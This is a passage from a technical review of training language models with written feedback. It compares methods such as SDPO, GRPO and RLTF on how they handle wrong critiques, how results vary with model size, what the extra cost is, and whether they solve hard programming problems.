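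These comparisons show that written feedback has a small or uncertain advantage in training the policy when the judge stays the same. The largest gains, on Song and colleagues' puzzles, came from a judge far larger than the policy.

### When the critique is wrong

Judges make mistakes, and the damage depends on how a method uses their critiques. CUT treats every critique as correct, so it penalizes good tokens when a criticism is false and imitates bad ones when praise is false. Xu and colleagues found that judges trained from their own 13-billion-parameter model often made such errors. A judge trained on 3,000 example judgments was of limited use. One trained on 5,000 raised the trained model's AlpacaEval score by 4.17 points, less than half the gain from GPT-4's judgments in the first online round.

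SDPO doesn't check the feedback either. If a misleading comment lowers the probability of a correct step, that step gets a negative advantage, even in a reply that passes every test. Hübotter and colleagues list misleading feedback as a limitation. They also acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the reward, whereas GRPO's are unbiased.

Self-distillation in RLTF is safer than predicting critiques because the revised reply is still scored. If a wrong critique leads to a wrong revision, and a quarter of the first attempts succeeded, the revision gets an advantage of −0.25 and becomes slightly less likely. This protection depends on the reward being accurate. On stories, where a model supplies both critique and grade, it can miss the same flaw in both. Predicting critiques offers no such protection, since the model learns to reproduce whatever the judge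 wrote.

Vague feedback does less harm. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write comments in the style of ordinary users, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". Comments like this are plentiful wherever people use chatbots. The model trained with them scored 32.8% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 27.0% before training.

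### Weak models and extra cost

A critique helps a model only if the model can connect it to the right part of the reply. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. The lead was large for Qwen3-8B and slight for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion one. The trend is encouraging for larger models, but none of the models tested is near the frontier.

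Training with SDPO takes only a little longer than with GRPO when the feedback is already available, as error messages are. SDPO recomputes the probabilities of an existing reply, which is much faster than writing a new one because the model can process all the tokens at once. RLTF and DITTO need a second reply and a critique from another model.

Human critiques are the slowest to collect because explaining a fault takes longer than assigning a score. Ye and Benton tried to save expert time by writing the expert's standards into a grading guide for the reward model. This took about 50 times fewer expert assessments than grading every story, but it recovered at most 35% of the possible improvement. Fine-tuning the grader recovered about 80% with up to 20 times fewer assessments.

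### Replies the model has not tried

All these methods can keep the main benefit of on-policy training, because the feedback can be about replies the current model wrote. To test whether this matters, Hübotter and colleagues had the self-teacher write its own replies and trained the student on the successful ones. The student scored 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 48.8% with SDPO, and lost more of its other skills. That version also required twice as many generated replies.

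Written feedback can also help when every reply in a group fails and the scores give no signal, because an error message can still change the probabilities of tokens the model has not sampled. GOLF and R3L use critiques to produce a successful reply that ordinary sampling missed.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this on single programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. The model attempted one problem repeatedly, and SDPO updated the model on the feedback after each batch of 16 attempts. On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the earlier feedback in the prompt without updating the model. For one problem, only SDPO found a solution, after 321 attempts.

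For 78% of the hard problems, the starting model never produced a correct program when given the feedback from one attempt. The feedback therefore did not simply give the solution away, and solutions came from many small corrections. Nine problems are a small sample, and the researchers had excluded those that no method could solve. The approach also depends on messages that differ with the mistake. If every failed program returned only "wrong answer", the message would add little to a score of zero.
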